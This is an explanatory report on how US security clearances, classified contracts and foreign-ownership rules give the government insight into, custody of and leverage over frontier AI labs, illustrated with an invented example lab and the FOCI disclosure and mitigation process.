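# Security clearances, classified contracts and foreign-ownership rules as channels of state access to AI labs

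## What a clearance is, and what "access to model weights" can mean

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person or company may receive its secrets. Governments clear private firms so that they can buy secret work from them, and they now buy AI models too. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since that year) signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four of the companies ("labs") that build the most capable models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept, a US news outlet, sued to obtain. The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to combat, and tools based on those prototypes now run across the department's classified networks.

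A lab that sells to its government's armed forces or intelligence agencies gives that government some access to itself, because it accepts background checks on its staff, inspections, reporting duties and limits on its owners. How much access the government gains is harder to say, partly because the rules are written to protect the government's secrets. The main rulebook in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), safeguards the government's classified information once a contractor has it, and uses "access" to mean the ability and opportunity to learn that information. Whatever the government learns of the lab's own secrets is mostly a by-product of these rules.

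The company consents to these standing arrangements. Other bodies of law cover court orders for a lab's records and intelligence agencies' covert copying of its files, neither of which requires the company's consent.

### Levels, people and companies

US officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm to national security they would expect from its disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies it must be able to identify or describe that damage. Only officials with written authority can make this first decision. A contractor's employees make a more limited one, called derivative classification, when they mark new material as classified because it contains or reveals information that is already classified. A lab that stamps "confidential" on its own training plans is therefore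 marking them as a trade secret, not classifying them.

A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) or special access programs. SCI concerns intelligence sources, methods and analysis, and can be shared only within access systems that the Director of National Intelligence sets up. Special access programs similarly restrict access to other projects that need more protection than the ordinary classification levels give.

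A personnel clearance is the government's decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Before a cleared engineer can read a Secret document, she must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and someone who already holds the information must decide that she needs it for her work.

A facility clearance is the corresponding decision about a company. Despite its name, under the Code of Federal Regulations it applies to a legal entity and does not authorise that entity to store classified material in any building. Computer systems need separate approval from an official, who assesses a system and authorises it to process classified data. A system or cloud region approved up to a stated classification level is an accredited enclave. For AI models, the enclave may well matter more than the guarded office.

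A company needs its own clearance, even if its staff are already cleared. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat programme must all hold clearances at the company's level. The company must also either get clearances for the other people who control it or formally exclude them from classified information. Agencies may also give classified information to individuals they choose, outside the industrial programme. For example, an agency could brief a lab's chief executive about a foreign hacking campaign even if the lab had no clearance.

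A classified contract makes a company subject to the rulebook. A contract is classified if the company cannot perform it without access to classified information, even if the text of the contract is public. The duties also apply to bids and negotiations that require such access, and to work that doesn't require classified information but where people cannot reasonably be prevented from seeing or hearing it.

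### Who runs the American system

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) dates from Executive Order 12829 of 6 January 1993, which set up a single scheme for protecting classified information in private hands. Its manual became a federal regulation in 2021, and the Code of Federal Regulations gave contractors six months from 24 February of that year to comply with nearly all of it. The Information Security Oversight Office's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018) describes how five "cognizant security agencies" divide oversight of companies, each responsible for particular information, programmes or agencies. A company comes under one of them when it competes for or wins a contract that involves that agency's classified information.

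| Agency | Its part in the programme | When an AI lab would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Issues the rulebook; oversees its own contractors and those of agencies that have agreements with it | It sells to the armed forces |
| Department of Energy | Controls access to nuclear weapons data | Its model or staff work with such data |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Controls classified information in its own programmes | Rarely, if ever |
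| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Controls SCI | Its work touches intelligence sources and methods |
| Department of Homeland Security | Shares classified cyber-threat information with operators of critical infrastructure | It joins that sharing programme |

Homeland Security's approval for its sharing programme does not count as a facility clearance. The National Security Agency is not one of the five, but it controls communications security material such as cryptographic keys, so a lab that needs such material must also satisfy that agency.

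The Pentagon delegates the daily work to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears and inspects companies for the Pentagon and for the agencies that have signed agreements with it. Most labs with defence work will deal with DCSA, and it knows more than any other office about a lab's security in general. However, the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary can remove a special access program from its oversight.

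So "the government" is several offices that have different files but share information. Agency heads must promptly tell the responsible security office about anything that could count against a contractor's or an employee's clearance, and they must try not to duplicate one another's inspections. What a lab tells one agency about a security failure is therefore likely to reach another.

### What model weights are

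The AI models these labs sell consist mainly of numbers called weights. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them, using vast amounts of text and other data, until the model gives useful output. Anyone with a usable copy of the trained weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

Most customers never get a copy of the weights. They send text to the developer's machines through an interface and receive text back. The developer can keep records of the requests, refuse some of them, replace the model with a new version or close the account. It loses most of this control once someone else has a copy on their own machine. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that people who run models with public weights on their own computers need not share their data with the developer, which is good for confidentiality but also makes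 them harder to monitor for misuse.

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, considered what a thief would gain by stealing a model's weights. The weights are the product of all the spending on computing, data and better methods that goes into making a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need computing, data and methods to reproduce the weights, but someone with a stolen copy needs only the model's architecture, which they might work out from the weights, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

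A government that hosts a model under contract may face limits that a thief would not. Its contract may forbid it to retrain the model or use it for certain purposes, and the software around the weights may restrict what its staff can do. But the developer cannot inspect the government's machines, so a contractual promise gives it less control than the ability to shut off access from its own data centre. On an isolated classified network, the developer may learn of a breach of the contract only if someone with a clearance reports it.

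*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the know-how behind them, such as training methods and ways of selecting data. Someone who obtains the weight file can use the model's capabilities immediately, while someone who obtains the know-how can build future models if they have the computers and engineers. Some of the most valuable know-how is short enough to pass on in a conversation, so a visiting official with no access to the lab's servers could in principle leave with more valuable information than a colleague who administers one.

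### The example lab

An invented company, the example lab, will illustrate the rules. It is incorporated in the United States and has 3,000 employees, of whom 150 need clearances for government work. A Gulf state's sovereign fund holds 6% of its shares, with no voting rights. One copy of the lab's 500-billion-parameter model is stored in a Secret-level cloud. Each parameter is one of the numbers in the weights and takes up 2 bytes, so the copy is 1 terabyte (1 trillion bytes).

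A terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, but running the model requires thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. A copy is therefore "usable" only to someone with the right hardware, which most thieves lack but any government with an AI programme has.

The lab's project needs 150 personnel clearances, a facility clearance at Secret or above, and a cloud with its own accreditation. None of these approvals by itself entitles a government employee to open the terabyte file. The other 2,850 employees, 95% of the staff, need no clearance, and they may include most of the people who know how the lab trains its models. The fund is a foreign interest under the NISPOM whether or not it has votes, because the term covers any foreign government and any business organised under foreign law.

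### Insight, custody and leverage

"Access" to such a lab can mean that a government knows things about the company, holds its model or can influence its decisions. In practice, a government can have one of these without the others.

Insight is what a government learns about a lab's models, staff, plans or security. It can come from inspections, forms or ordinary joint work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories, mentions earlier projects with OpenAI that assessed how well the company's models reason. Testers can learn what a model can and cannot do this way without having a copy of the weights. Defence contracts can also provide insight. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher whom Biddle interviewed, described engineers working "in lockstep" with the department, which would probably learn a good deal about a supplier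 by working that closely with it for long.

Custody is physical or administrative control of a machine on which a copy of the weights is stored or run. A host that holds the encryption keys has more custody than one that can only switch the machine on and off. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, was running on Venado, a government supercomputer on a classified network, for researchers at three national laboratories. Running a model requires loading its weights into the machine's memory, so the government controlled the hardware that held o3's weights. This was a change of practice from October 2023, when, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI stated that it did not distribute its proprietary, unreleased weights beyond itself and Microsoft, its technology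 partner, and that outsiders reached its most capable models through an interface. The Los Alamos announcement does not state whether laboratory staff may copy or alter the weights.

Leverage is the power to change a lab's decisions by granting, withholding or threatening something it needs. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The designation did not stand, but on TechRadar's account Google and OpenAI heeded the warning, and both now allow any lawful government purpose. The Pentagon also began moving its classified work to other suppliers, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that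 officials were close to completing the move. Leverage can still fail, as Anthropic had not given way on the two uses when the Pentagon imposed the designation.

A government can have one of these without the others. A DCSA inspector who reviews the example lab's security records and interviews its cleared staff gains insight, perhaps a lot of it, but no copy of anything. A government technician who administers the machines in the Secret-level cloud has custody of a terabyte of model weights. He could learn little from them about the lab's finances, staff or next model, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. A contracting officer who has seen neither the records nor the machines can threaten to cancel the contract, which is leverage if the lab needs the money.

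Custody may even leave the government dependent on the lab. The copy in the cloud doesn't change, while the lab goes on training better models. If the agency wants the next model, it has to ask the lab, which could withhold it. The three forms of access therefore shouldn't be ranked with insight as the mildest and custody as the most severe. A government that plans to use a model this year may care most about custody, while one that hopes to build its own would probably prefer the know-how.

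Custody, insight and leverage can, however, lead to one another. An agency with custody of a model and the right to run tests can study it for months without the developer watching. With enough leverage, an agency can ask for more inspections, or for a copy of the weights, as a condition of a contract. And an agency that knows a lab is short of cash, or that half its revenue depends on one clearance, can use that knowledge to put pressure on the lab.

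## How a company gets and keeps a facility clearance

### Finding a sponsor

An AI lab cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, it needs a sponsor to request one, either a government contracting office or a company that already has a clearance. The sponsor can make the request as soon as the lab needs classified information to take part, which may be while the lab is still bidding. A lab that can write its bid without classified information can usually bid first and get its clearance later.

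The request goes to DCSA, which may approve it, deny it or ask for more information, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide for employers, reports that DCSA often rejects requests because they show no real need for classified information or contradict the contract's own security form. A need for background checks or entry to a military base is not enough.

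This gives a contracting office some leverage over a lab that wants classified work, but the leverage is limited because another agency might sponsor the lab, or the lab could join a project as a subcontractor. According to Jones, a cleared company that plans to give classified work to an uncleared subcontractor must ask for the subcontractor's clearance process to begin. DCSA still makes the clearance decision in every case.

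If the sponsor is a government office that has already signed the contract, it must send the statement of work, its written authorisation and DD Form 254 (the contract security classification specification), according to Department of Defense slides. The lab's employees use this form, along with other classification guidance, to decide how to mark the new material they produce. If an engineer at the example lab writes up the model's mistakes on a Secret task, the form should help her tell whether her notes are Secret too.

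The Code of Federal Regulations applies the NISPOM to agreements, licences and grants as well as contracts, because the test is whether the company will receive classified information. The Pentagon buys many prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules, but a lab that will receive classified information under one must still follow the NISPOM. The regulations also explicitly cover cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory can lend a company staff and equipment but cannot pay it. An AI lab could therefore take on all the duties of a cleared contractor without receiving any government money.

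### The papers and the three officials

DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025) lists the lab's deadlines, counting the day DCSA accepts the request as Day 1. The lab must upload its documents by Day 20, when DCSA checks them for completeness and signs of risk. Its key managers must apply for personnel clearances by Day 45.

The documents are mostly about who owns and runs the company. DCSA requires records for 100% of the ownership, according to its 2024 slides. If the applicant has a parent company, the parent must also send its bylaws or operating agreement, a list of its key managers with their citizenship, its ownership records and a form on foreign interests. The example lab therefore has to account for the Gulf fund's 6% and for every other shareholder. According to a December 2025 DCSA newsletter relayed by Jones, there are 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year, and DCSA returns 67% of them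 as incomplete. Many companies send a chart of their staff when DCSA wants a chart of the companies above them, up to whoever controls the ultimate parent.

At this stage the government learns about the lab's ownership and management. If the lab is a private company, this may be more than the public or even most employees know. The paperwork doesn't cover how the lab trains its models, and the government doesn't get a copy of the weights.

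The three officials who must hold clearances have different duties, although one employee can fill more than one of the posts:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the company's operations. She must stay fully informed about its classified work and cannot delegate her accountability for it.
- The facility security officer directs the protection of classified information from day to day.
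- The insider-threat official runs a programme to detect employees who might misuse their access.

The company cannot exclude any of these officials to get its first clearance. In the example lab, the senior management official is presumably the chief executive, so the lab's plans depend on whether she agrees to a background investigation and on its result. The rulebook also requires these officials to be US citizens, barring exceptional circumstances. A lab whose founder and chief executive is not a US citizen might therefore have to put its classified work in a subsidiary that someone else runs.

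### Directors: clear them or shut them out

Besides these three, the list of key management personnel covers anyone who owns a majority of the company or who can directly or indirectly influence its management or its classified work. Jones points out that a silent investor with a veto on the board would count. DCSA has to agree to the list. It then decides which of the additional people need clearances and which the company may formally exclude.

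To exclude a director, the governing board passes a resolution and sends DCSA a copy. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out its wording. The board affirms that the director does not need classified information, will not have it, and can be excluded from all of it. It also affirms that her position would not let her "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in performing classified contracts. A second version is for people who may see some levels of classified material but not others, such as Secret but not Top Secret.

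The second promise seems much harder to make honestly than the first. A lab can keep a director out of a meeting or off a computer system. But suppose a committee of the example lab's board can stop the release of any model it considers unsafe. A member of that committee could delay a model that a classified project needed. It is unclear from the wording whether she would then hold a position that lets her adversely affect the contract, and DCSA could reasonably decide that she needs a clearance. If she refused to apply for one, the lab might have to choose between changing her powers and losing the work.

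Excluding directors also has a drawback for the company, because they still vote on its budget and strategy but can't be told what the classified part of the business does. If only a few directors have clearances, the rest must rely on their judgment about that work.

A company that already has a clearance gets some flexibility when its managers change. It can temporarily exclude a new chief executive from classified information while investigators check her background, as long as a cleared employee can carry out her security duties. The resolution excluding her leaves out the promise about influence, which a chief executive could hardly make. The company cannot exclude its security officer or insider-threat official, even temporarily.

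### The tests and the decision

The eCFR text sets nine conditions, several of them fairly factual. Among other things, the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose, exist under US or recognised tribal law, be located in the United States, have a record of integrity, fill the three posts, and have enough cleared employees to follow the rules. It must also meet any further requirements that the responsible agency or the law imposes.

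The other two conditions depend on the government's judgement. Foreign ownership, control or influence must not be so great that a clearance would be against the national interest, and the company must not pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security. The rule does not define that risk, so officials have broad discretion to refuse a company that passes every factual test. The example lab seems to pass those tests once its three officials have clearances, which leaves the Gulf fund's stake as the main question.

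DCSA can, at its sole discretion, grant an interim clearance while the full investigations continue. Jones cites a 2021 DCSA handbook that lists three conditions: the key managers have clearances at the interim level, the company has completed its orientation, and it has no unresolved foreign ownership. The last condition could rule out an interim clearance for the example lab. An agency can also request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract if it explains why the need is compelling and accepts the risk in writing.

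A final clearance has no expiry date, but the company must keep meeting the conditions for it and submit to security reviews. It must also report any impending bankruptcy and any change in its control, key managers, name or address. Other agencies generally accept the clearance decision without repeating the process.

### How long it takes

DCSA does not publish an average time for clearing a company. Jones quotes its explanation that there are too "many variables" to give a timeline. She also cites budget figures for fiscal year 2025, in which DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances and had 247 cases pending, but these figures don't show how long a case takes. With its new computer system, DCSA (2026) aims to vet companies within 14 days of receiving their papers in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest, but these targets don't describe its current performance.

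The managers' personnel clearances are probably the slowest part for a lab that is new to government work. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret, for the fastest 90% of industry cases in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. DCSA has since switched to reporting averages over all cases. ClearanceJobs reports an average of 243 days for Top Secret and, for Secret, 59 days for the investigation and 117 for the decision that follows. Because the method changed, the newer figures can't show whether the process has slowed.

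Suppose the example lab's chief executive has never had a clearance and applies for Secret on Day 45. If her case takes the average 176 days and nothing else causes a delay, the lab could get its final clearance on about Day 221, roughly seven months in. DCSA could hardly meet its 14-day target for this lab unless it excludes the time her investigation takes. A lab that hires managers with current clearances could get its clearance much sooner.

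Vetting the engineers affects the timing less. Those who need classified information for the bid can be vetted at the same time as the company, and the company's clearance does not depend on the result unless one of them holds a mandatory post. However, none of them can see classified information until both they and the company are cleared.

### Three ways to limit the lab's exposure

The example lab could limit how much of the company enters this system by setting up a subsidiary for the 150 employees who need clearances and leaving the other 2,850 in the parent company. DCSA examines a parent and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, that clearance must be at the same level as the subsidiary's or higher. Otherwise, the companies can exclude the parent with the same kind of resolution they use to exclude a director.

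A subsidiary is a separate legal entity, while a "government division" is usually part of the company. If the lab opened a branch office for classified work instead of a subsidiary, its head office would need a clearance as high as that of its highest-cleared branch.

Doing the classified work through a subsidiary would only partly shield the parent. The parent would still have to give DCSA its ownership records and its list of managers. To stay uncleared, it would also have to be unable to harm the classified work, which is hard to show if it trains the model the work depends on. If the parent could withhold the next version of the model, DCSA would have a good reason to insist on clearing it. The case for leaving the parent uncleared is stronger if the subsidiary has its own copy of the model and enough engineers to maintain it.

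The lab next chooses whether to keep classified material on its own premises. To do so, it would need a government requirement for the storage and separate approval of its safeguards, in addition to its facility clearance. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, finds that about 5,000 cleared facilities, or 40% of the total, have no classified material or classified computer systems on site. Their employees use government sites or the premises of other cleared contractors. The example lab could do the same, since its classified copy of the model is in someone else's cloud.

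A company can save a lot of time by using another organisation's secure premises or systems instead of building its own. The minutes of NISPPAC (2026), an advisory committee of officials and contractors, record an industry complaint that accrediting facilities takes 12 to 18 months. The complaint apparently concerns secure premises, not the company's clearance. The minutes also describe a pilot that lets small defence contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems without building their own facilities. A lab with 3,000 employees may be too large for the pilot, but it could still arrange to work at a cleared partner's site.

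Finally, the lab could leave all classified work to a cleared cloud provider or prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract with the government). The partner's employees would run the lab's model on classified data. The lab would not need a facility clearance as long as it was not the prime contractor and its own staff had no access to classified information. If one of its employees logged in to fix a problem and could see classified data, the lab would need a clearance even if the data never left the partner's building.

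A prime contractor needs a facility clearance at least as high as those of its subcontractors, even if only the subcontractors see classified information. So a lab that sells directly to the Pentagon needs its own clearance even if it hires a cloud company to do the classified work. The lab might not need one if the cloud company held the Pentagon contract and bought the lab's model.

Under this last arrangement, the government or its contractor holds the model but doesn't get the insight into the lab that the clearance process provides. But without cleared staff, the lab can't check for itself how the customer uses the model or why the model fails on a classified task. A lab that wants to enforce limits on military use might therefore prefer a clearance, even though getting one reveals more about its owners and managers.

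### Which AI labs have a clearance?

GAO counts more than 12,500 cleared facilities, and DCSA refers to over 10,000 cleared companies. The first number is probably higher because some companies have several facilities. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a particular AI lab is among them, because the rulebook forbids companies from using their facility clearance for advertising. Companies may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, but these ads don't reveal which legal entity holds the facility clearance or at what level.

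The evidence cited here doesn't confirm whether Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI or any of their subsidiaries has a facility clearance. The four labs' 2025 Pentagon contracts alone don't prove it, because a lab can do unclassified work under a defence contract. OpenAI's o3 was installed on a classified network at Los Alamos, but government staff could have run the model without showing OpenAI any classified data. A contract document or company filing that named the cleared entity would be much better evidence.

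## Foreign owners: what must be disclosed and what the government can impose

The Gulf fund's 6% stake is the main remaining obstacle to the example lab getting a clearance. DCSA assesses such stakes as possible foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the eCFR rule on FOCI, the government intends to allow foreign investment where it is consistent with national security, because it can help US industry. A foreign shareholder therefore doesn't automatically disqualify a lab, but DCSA can require the lab to change its governance as a condition of the clearance.

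### What counts as foreign influence

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters in the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. The power can come from shares, a contract or a say in electing a single board member. The definition includes power that a foreign government has not used but could use in future.

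An AI lab could meet this definition even if none of its secrets were at risk. If a foreign state owned the data centres where the example lab trains its next model, the state could close them and delay a model that a classified project needs, without seeing any classified information.

DCSA weighs eight factors together. It considers any record of espionage against US targets, whether a foreign government owns or controls part of the company, and what security agreements the United States has with the country concerned. It also considers any penalties the company has received for transferring technology without permission, its wider record of obeying US laws and contracts, and the sensitivity of the information it would receive. The last two factors are the source and extent of the foreign interest, through every layer of parent companies, and anything else that suggests a foreign interest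 could control or influence the business. The rule doesn't assign weights to the factors or set a passing score. A 6% stake held by a private investor from an allied country might matter little, but much more if held by a state that spies on US companies.

A first-time applicant under FOCI can't receive classified information until DCSA accepts its safeguards. A company that already has a clearance may keep it while it negotiates in good faith, as long as nothing suggests that classified information is at risk. If the company refuses to negotiate, DCSA will invalidate the clearance. Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328* cites GAO's description of invalidation as an interim measure that makes the company ineligible for new classified contracts or material. If no safeguard could remove the risk, DCSA will revoke the clearance. The company can appeal DCSA's findings, but the government reserves the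 right to impose any restriction it believes necessary. The leverage this gives the government depends on how much the lab would lose by giving up its classified work.

### The disclosure form

The lab discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. The table below summarises the form's nine questions from the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), with examples of why an AI lab might answer yes. The current edition dates from February 2026, according to *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), a page from GSA, the US government's purchasing agency. Jones reports that this edition still has nine questions and the same thresholds for ownership and income.

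| Question | The lab must answer yes if | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign persons own 5% or more of any class of its shares | A sovereign fund joins a funding round |
| 2 | It owns 10% or more of a foreign business | It opens an overseas subsidiary |
| 3 | A foreign person sits on its board or holds a management position | Its head of research is not a US citizen |
| 4 | A foreign person could control appointments to its board or management, or direct any of its decisions | An investor can veto a merger |
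| 5 | It has any contract, grant, side letter or arrangement with a foreign person | It has foreign customers, or sponsors an engineer's visa |
| 6 | It has debts or other obligations to a foreign person | It borrows abroad to buy chips |
| 7 | One foreign person provides 5% or more of its revenue or net income, or all of them together provide 15% or more | It sells a large licence overseas |
| 8 | One of its managers works for, advises or represents a foreign person | An executive advises a foreign ministry |
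| 9 | Anything else suggests that a foreign person could influence it in a way that endangers government information or contracts | A foreign state threatens a manager's relatives |

Question 1 applies to each class of shares separately. If the example lab had put its non-voting shares in a separate class, the Gulf fund might own most of that class while holding only 6% of the company. Question 4 also covers unused powers, so the lab must disclose a veto even if the investor has never used it.

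Question 5 covers ordinary customers and suppliers, so nearly every large AI lab would have to answer yes. The lab doesn't have to ask every customer whether it is foreign, and it can give totals by country for numerous small relationships unrelated to defence. But it must name any foreign supplier whose products it uses in government work, and any foreign person who provides it with services such as computing, recruitment or technical know-how. DCSA could learn a good deal from the answers about which outsiders the lab depends on.

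Debt can give a lender influence without any shares. In Legal 500's *Understanding FOCI Mitigation* (2026), Andrew McAllister, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, gives the example of a foreign company that holds $20 million of a contractor's debt and might be able to convert it into shares or gain some power over how the contractor operates. On the form, a lab with foreign debt must describe the collateral and any terms that would let outsiders take over the lab's operations. It must also give its total assets and liabilities for the last three years. Loans from a US lender count too if foreign persons own or control that lender. For a lab that borrows heavily to buy computing power, these answers are probably among the most revealing in the file, because officials could learn from them how long the lab could manage without government contracts.

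A lab that answers yes to Question 1 must also hand over its shareholder agreements. If nominees hold 5% or more of its voting shares on behalf of owners they don't name, the lab must report whether any investor has tried, successfully or not, to influence its strategy or its choice of managers.

The Department of Defense estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average. Jones sensibly treats this as a minimum for a company with real foreign ownership. A company can lose its clearance over a false answer, and knowingly giving one is a crime.

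The lab must file the form again when its answers change significantly. If it has a clearance, it must also notify DCSA when it begins talks on a merger, acquisition or takeover by a foreign interest. In the notice, the lab names the potential buyer, describes the type of deal and proposes a way to limit the buyer's influence. It also sends copies of the purchase, loan and shareholder agreements. DCSA may therefore learn of a possible sale before most of the lab's employees do, and before CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, has opened a case.

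### Five remedies for foreign ownership

If the concern is a loan, a contract or foreign income, the lab may be able to end the arrangement, find other customers or separate the part of the company that does classified work. For foreign shareholdings, the eCFR describes five instruments, which DCSA can combine. The choice depends mainly on how much say the foreign owner has.

The lightest measure is a board resolution, which adds no new directors. It is used when a foreign owner has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a board seat. In the resolution, the board names the shareholder, describes its shares, and certifies that the shareholder does not need classified information, will not have access to it and can be kept from getting it. Directors and key managers receive copies, and the board confirms to DCSA every year that the resolution is still effective.

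A security control agreement applies when a foreign owner has a right to a board seat but doesn't effectively own or control the company. The company must add at least one outside director who is a US citizen with a clearance. The agreement doesn't limit the classified information the company can receive.

If the foreign owner effectively owns or controls the company, DCSA may accept a special security agreement. The owner keeps its board seats and a direct say in the business, but can't hold a majority of the seats. The company generally needs a separate government decision that its access is consistent with national security before it can see Top Secret, special access, intelligence, nuclear weapons or communications security information. If another agency controls the information, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear weapons data, that agency must agree. Jones puts the wait in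 those cases at 60 days or more. Some companies with owners in close allied countries don't need the separate decision.

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives its voting rights to US citizens who have clearances and government approval. These proxy holders all join the board and vote the owner's shares as they see fit, though the agreement may require the owner's consent for a few decisions, such as a sale, merger or bankruptcy filing. A voting trust works the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares. In both cases the owner keeps little more than the financial benefit, but the company can compete for any classified contract, as if it had no foreign owner.

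Proxy holders, trustees and outside directors must live in the United States and hold a clearance at the company's level. New appointees can't have been involved before with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. DCSA can also consider how many other boards they sit on. The government explicitly approves trustees and proxy holders. The rule doesn't specify who nominates outside directors, but DCSA can in effect block candidates by refusing them a clearance or finding that they are not independent enough.

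Except under a simple board resolution, the company must also set up a government security committee, a permanent committee of its board. Its members are the trustees, proxy holders or outside directors, and any company officers on the board who have clearances. They make sure the company follows the security rules, investigates violations promptly and reports them. The facility security officer, who would otherwise answer to the chief executive, advises the committee and works under its authority. Management can't appoint or replace that officer without the committee chairman's agreement.

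DCSA also approves plans for keeping the owner and the company apart. An electronic communications plan maps the company's networks, shows which ones the owner can reach, and covers firewalls, remote administration and separate email servers. A technology control plan governs visitors and employees who aren't US citizens, with measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas. Further plans may cover services that the owner and the company provide to each other, and offices close to the owner's. An AI lab that employs many foreign researchers might find the technology control plan the most disruptive, since it could divide teams that now work together.

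Each year DCSA meets the committee, and the chairman sends DCSA a written report. The report covers how the company has carried out the agreement, any breaches and its response to them. It must also describe upcoming changes in key managers and board members, the reasons for them, and any planned reorganisation, acquisition or sale. A private lab might otherwise tell outsiders none of this.

### The example lab at 6% and at 25%

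The Gulf fund's 6% stake triggers Question 1, and its investment contract triggers Question 5. The fund has no votes, so the answer to Question 4 is no unless the contract gives it some other power, such as a veto over the sale of the company. DCSA would still count a foreign government's part-ownership against the lab. But since the fund can't elect a director, a board resolution would probably be enough. The US government would learn who owns the lab and on what terms, and would receive a short certificate each year.

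Now suppose the fund raises its stake to 25%, with voting rights, and gains the right to fill one of nine board seats. The lab must file the form again. It answers yes to Question 3 if the fund's director is a foreign person. It probably also answers yes to Question 4, because the fund now controls an appointment to the board. If US shareholders still control the company, a security control agreement seems the natural remedy.

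The lab would need at least one outside director. If the chief executive also sits on the board, she and the outside director might be the only members of the lab's government security committee. The fund's director could not join the committee or see classified information, but could still vote on the lab's budget, as could the outside director. The committee would mainly oversee the 150 employees with clearances, while the electronic communications plan could affect anyone at the lab who exchanges data with the fund.

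DCSA might demand more, because the rule sets no percentage at which a foreign owner "effectively" controls a company. If thousands of small investors held the other 75%, the fund could be by far the largest voter, and DCSA might insist on a special security agreement. The lab could then need extra permission for Top Secret and intelligence work, which might be a serious drawback to taking the fund's money.

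### State-linked investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Gulf state investors have bought into all three labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, according to press reports at the time. xAI named MGX and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman among the investors in its December 2024 round, and Anthropic listed Qatar's fund in its September 2025 round. An investor's name on such a list doesn't show its percentage, votes or contract rights, which determine the remedy.

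Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a memo to staff, obtained by WIRED in July 2025, that the prospect of more money in later funding rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power over the company. He said Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for anything in return. Such influence is hard to record on a form because it may not rest on any written right. Question 9 is broad enough to cover it, but the lab has to judge whether it has anything to report.

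Outsiders are unlikely to see how any of these labs answered. The government treats a completed form as controlled information and, if the company marks it as confidential, will use the available exemptions to withhold it from freedom-of-information releases. A lab without a clearance may never have had to file the form.

### Extending the review to unclassified contracts

That could change under section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which requires the Pentagon to collect ownership information from companies with defence contracts above $5 million, whether or not they have clearances. The Pentagon did not propose the contracting rule until 7 May 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

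Under the proposal, bidders would file Standard Form 328 before submitting an offer. Contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a contract above the threshold unless DCSA's system listed the company as eligible. If the office that wants the work decided, with DCSA's advice, that a foreign interest posed a manageable risk, the company would have to agree to safeguards at the time of award and put them in place within 90 days. During the contract, the company would have three business days to report a change that might put it under FOCI. If DCSA then notified the company of a risk, the company would have ten business days to begin a plan and confirm that it would comply.

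The Pentagon estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 companies. It started with 3,774 companies with large awards, assumed an average of two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each winner, and multiplied the three numbers, so the result is a rough guess. Pillsbury, a law firm, expected annual FOCI reviews to rise from about 2,000 companies to more than 40,000.

The rule's exemption for commercial products and services might cover AI labs, since they sell much the same models to businesses. But the exemption would not apply if a senior official decided that a contract posed a potential risk because of "sensitive data, systems, or processes", which could easily describe an AI model that handles military data. The Pentagon has not yet named the official. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports complaints from lawyers and trade groups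 that the exemption is unclear and that the reviews could delay purchases. It is also uncertain whether the rule would cover "other transaction" agreements, because they are exempt from most procurement rules.

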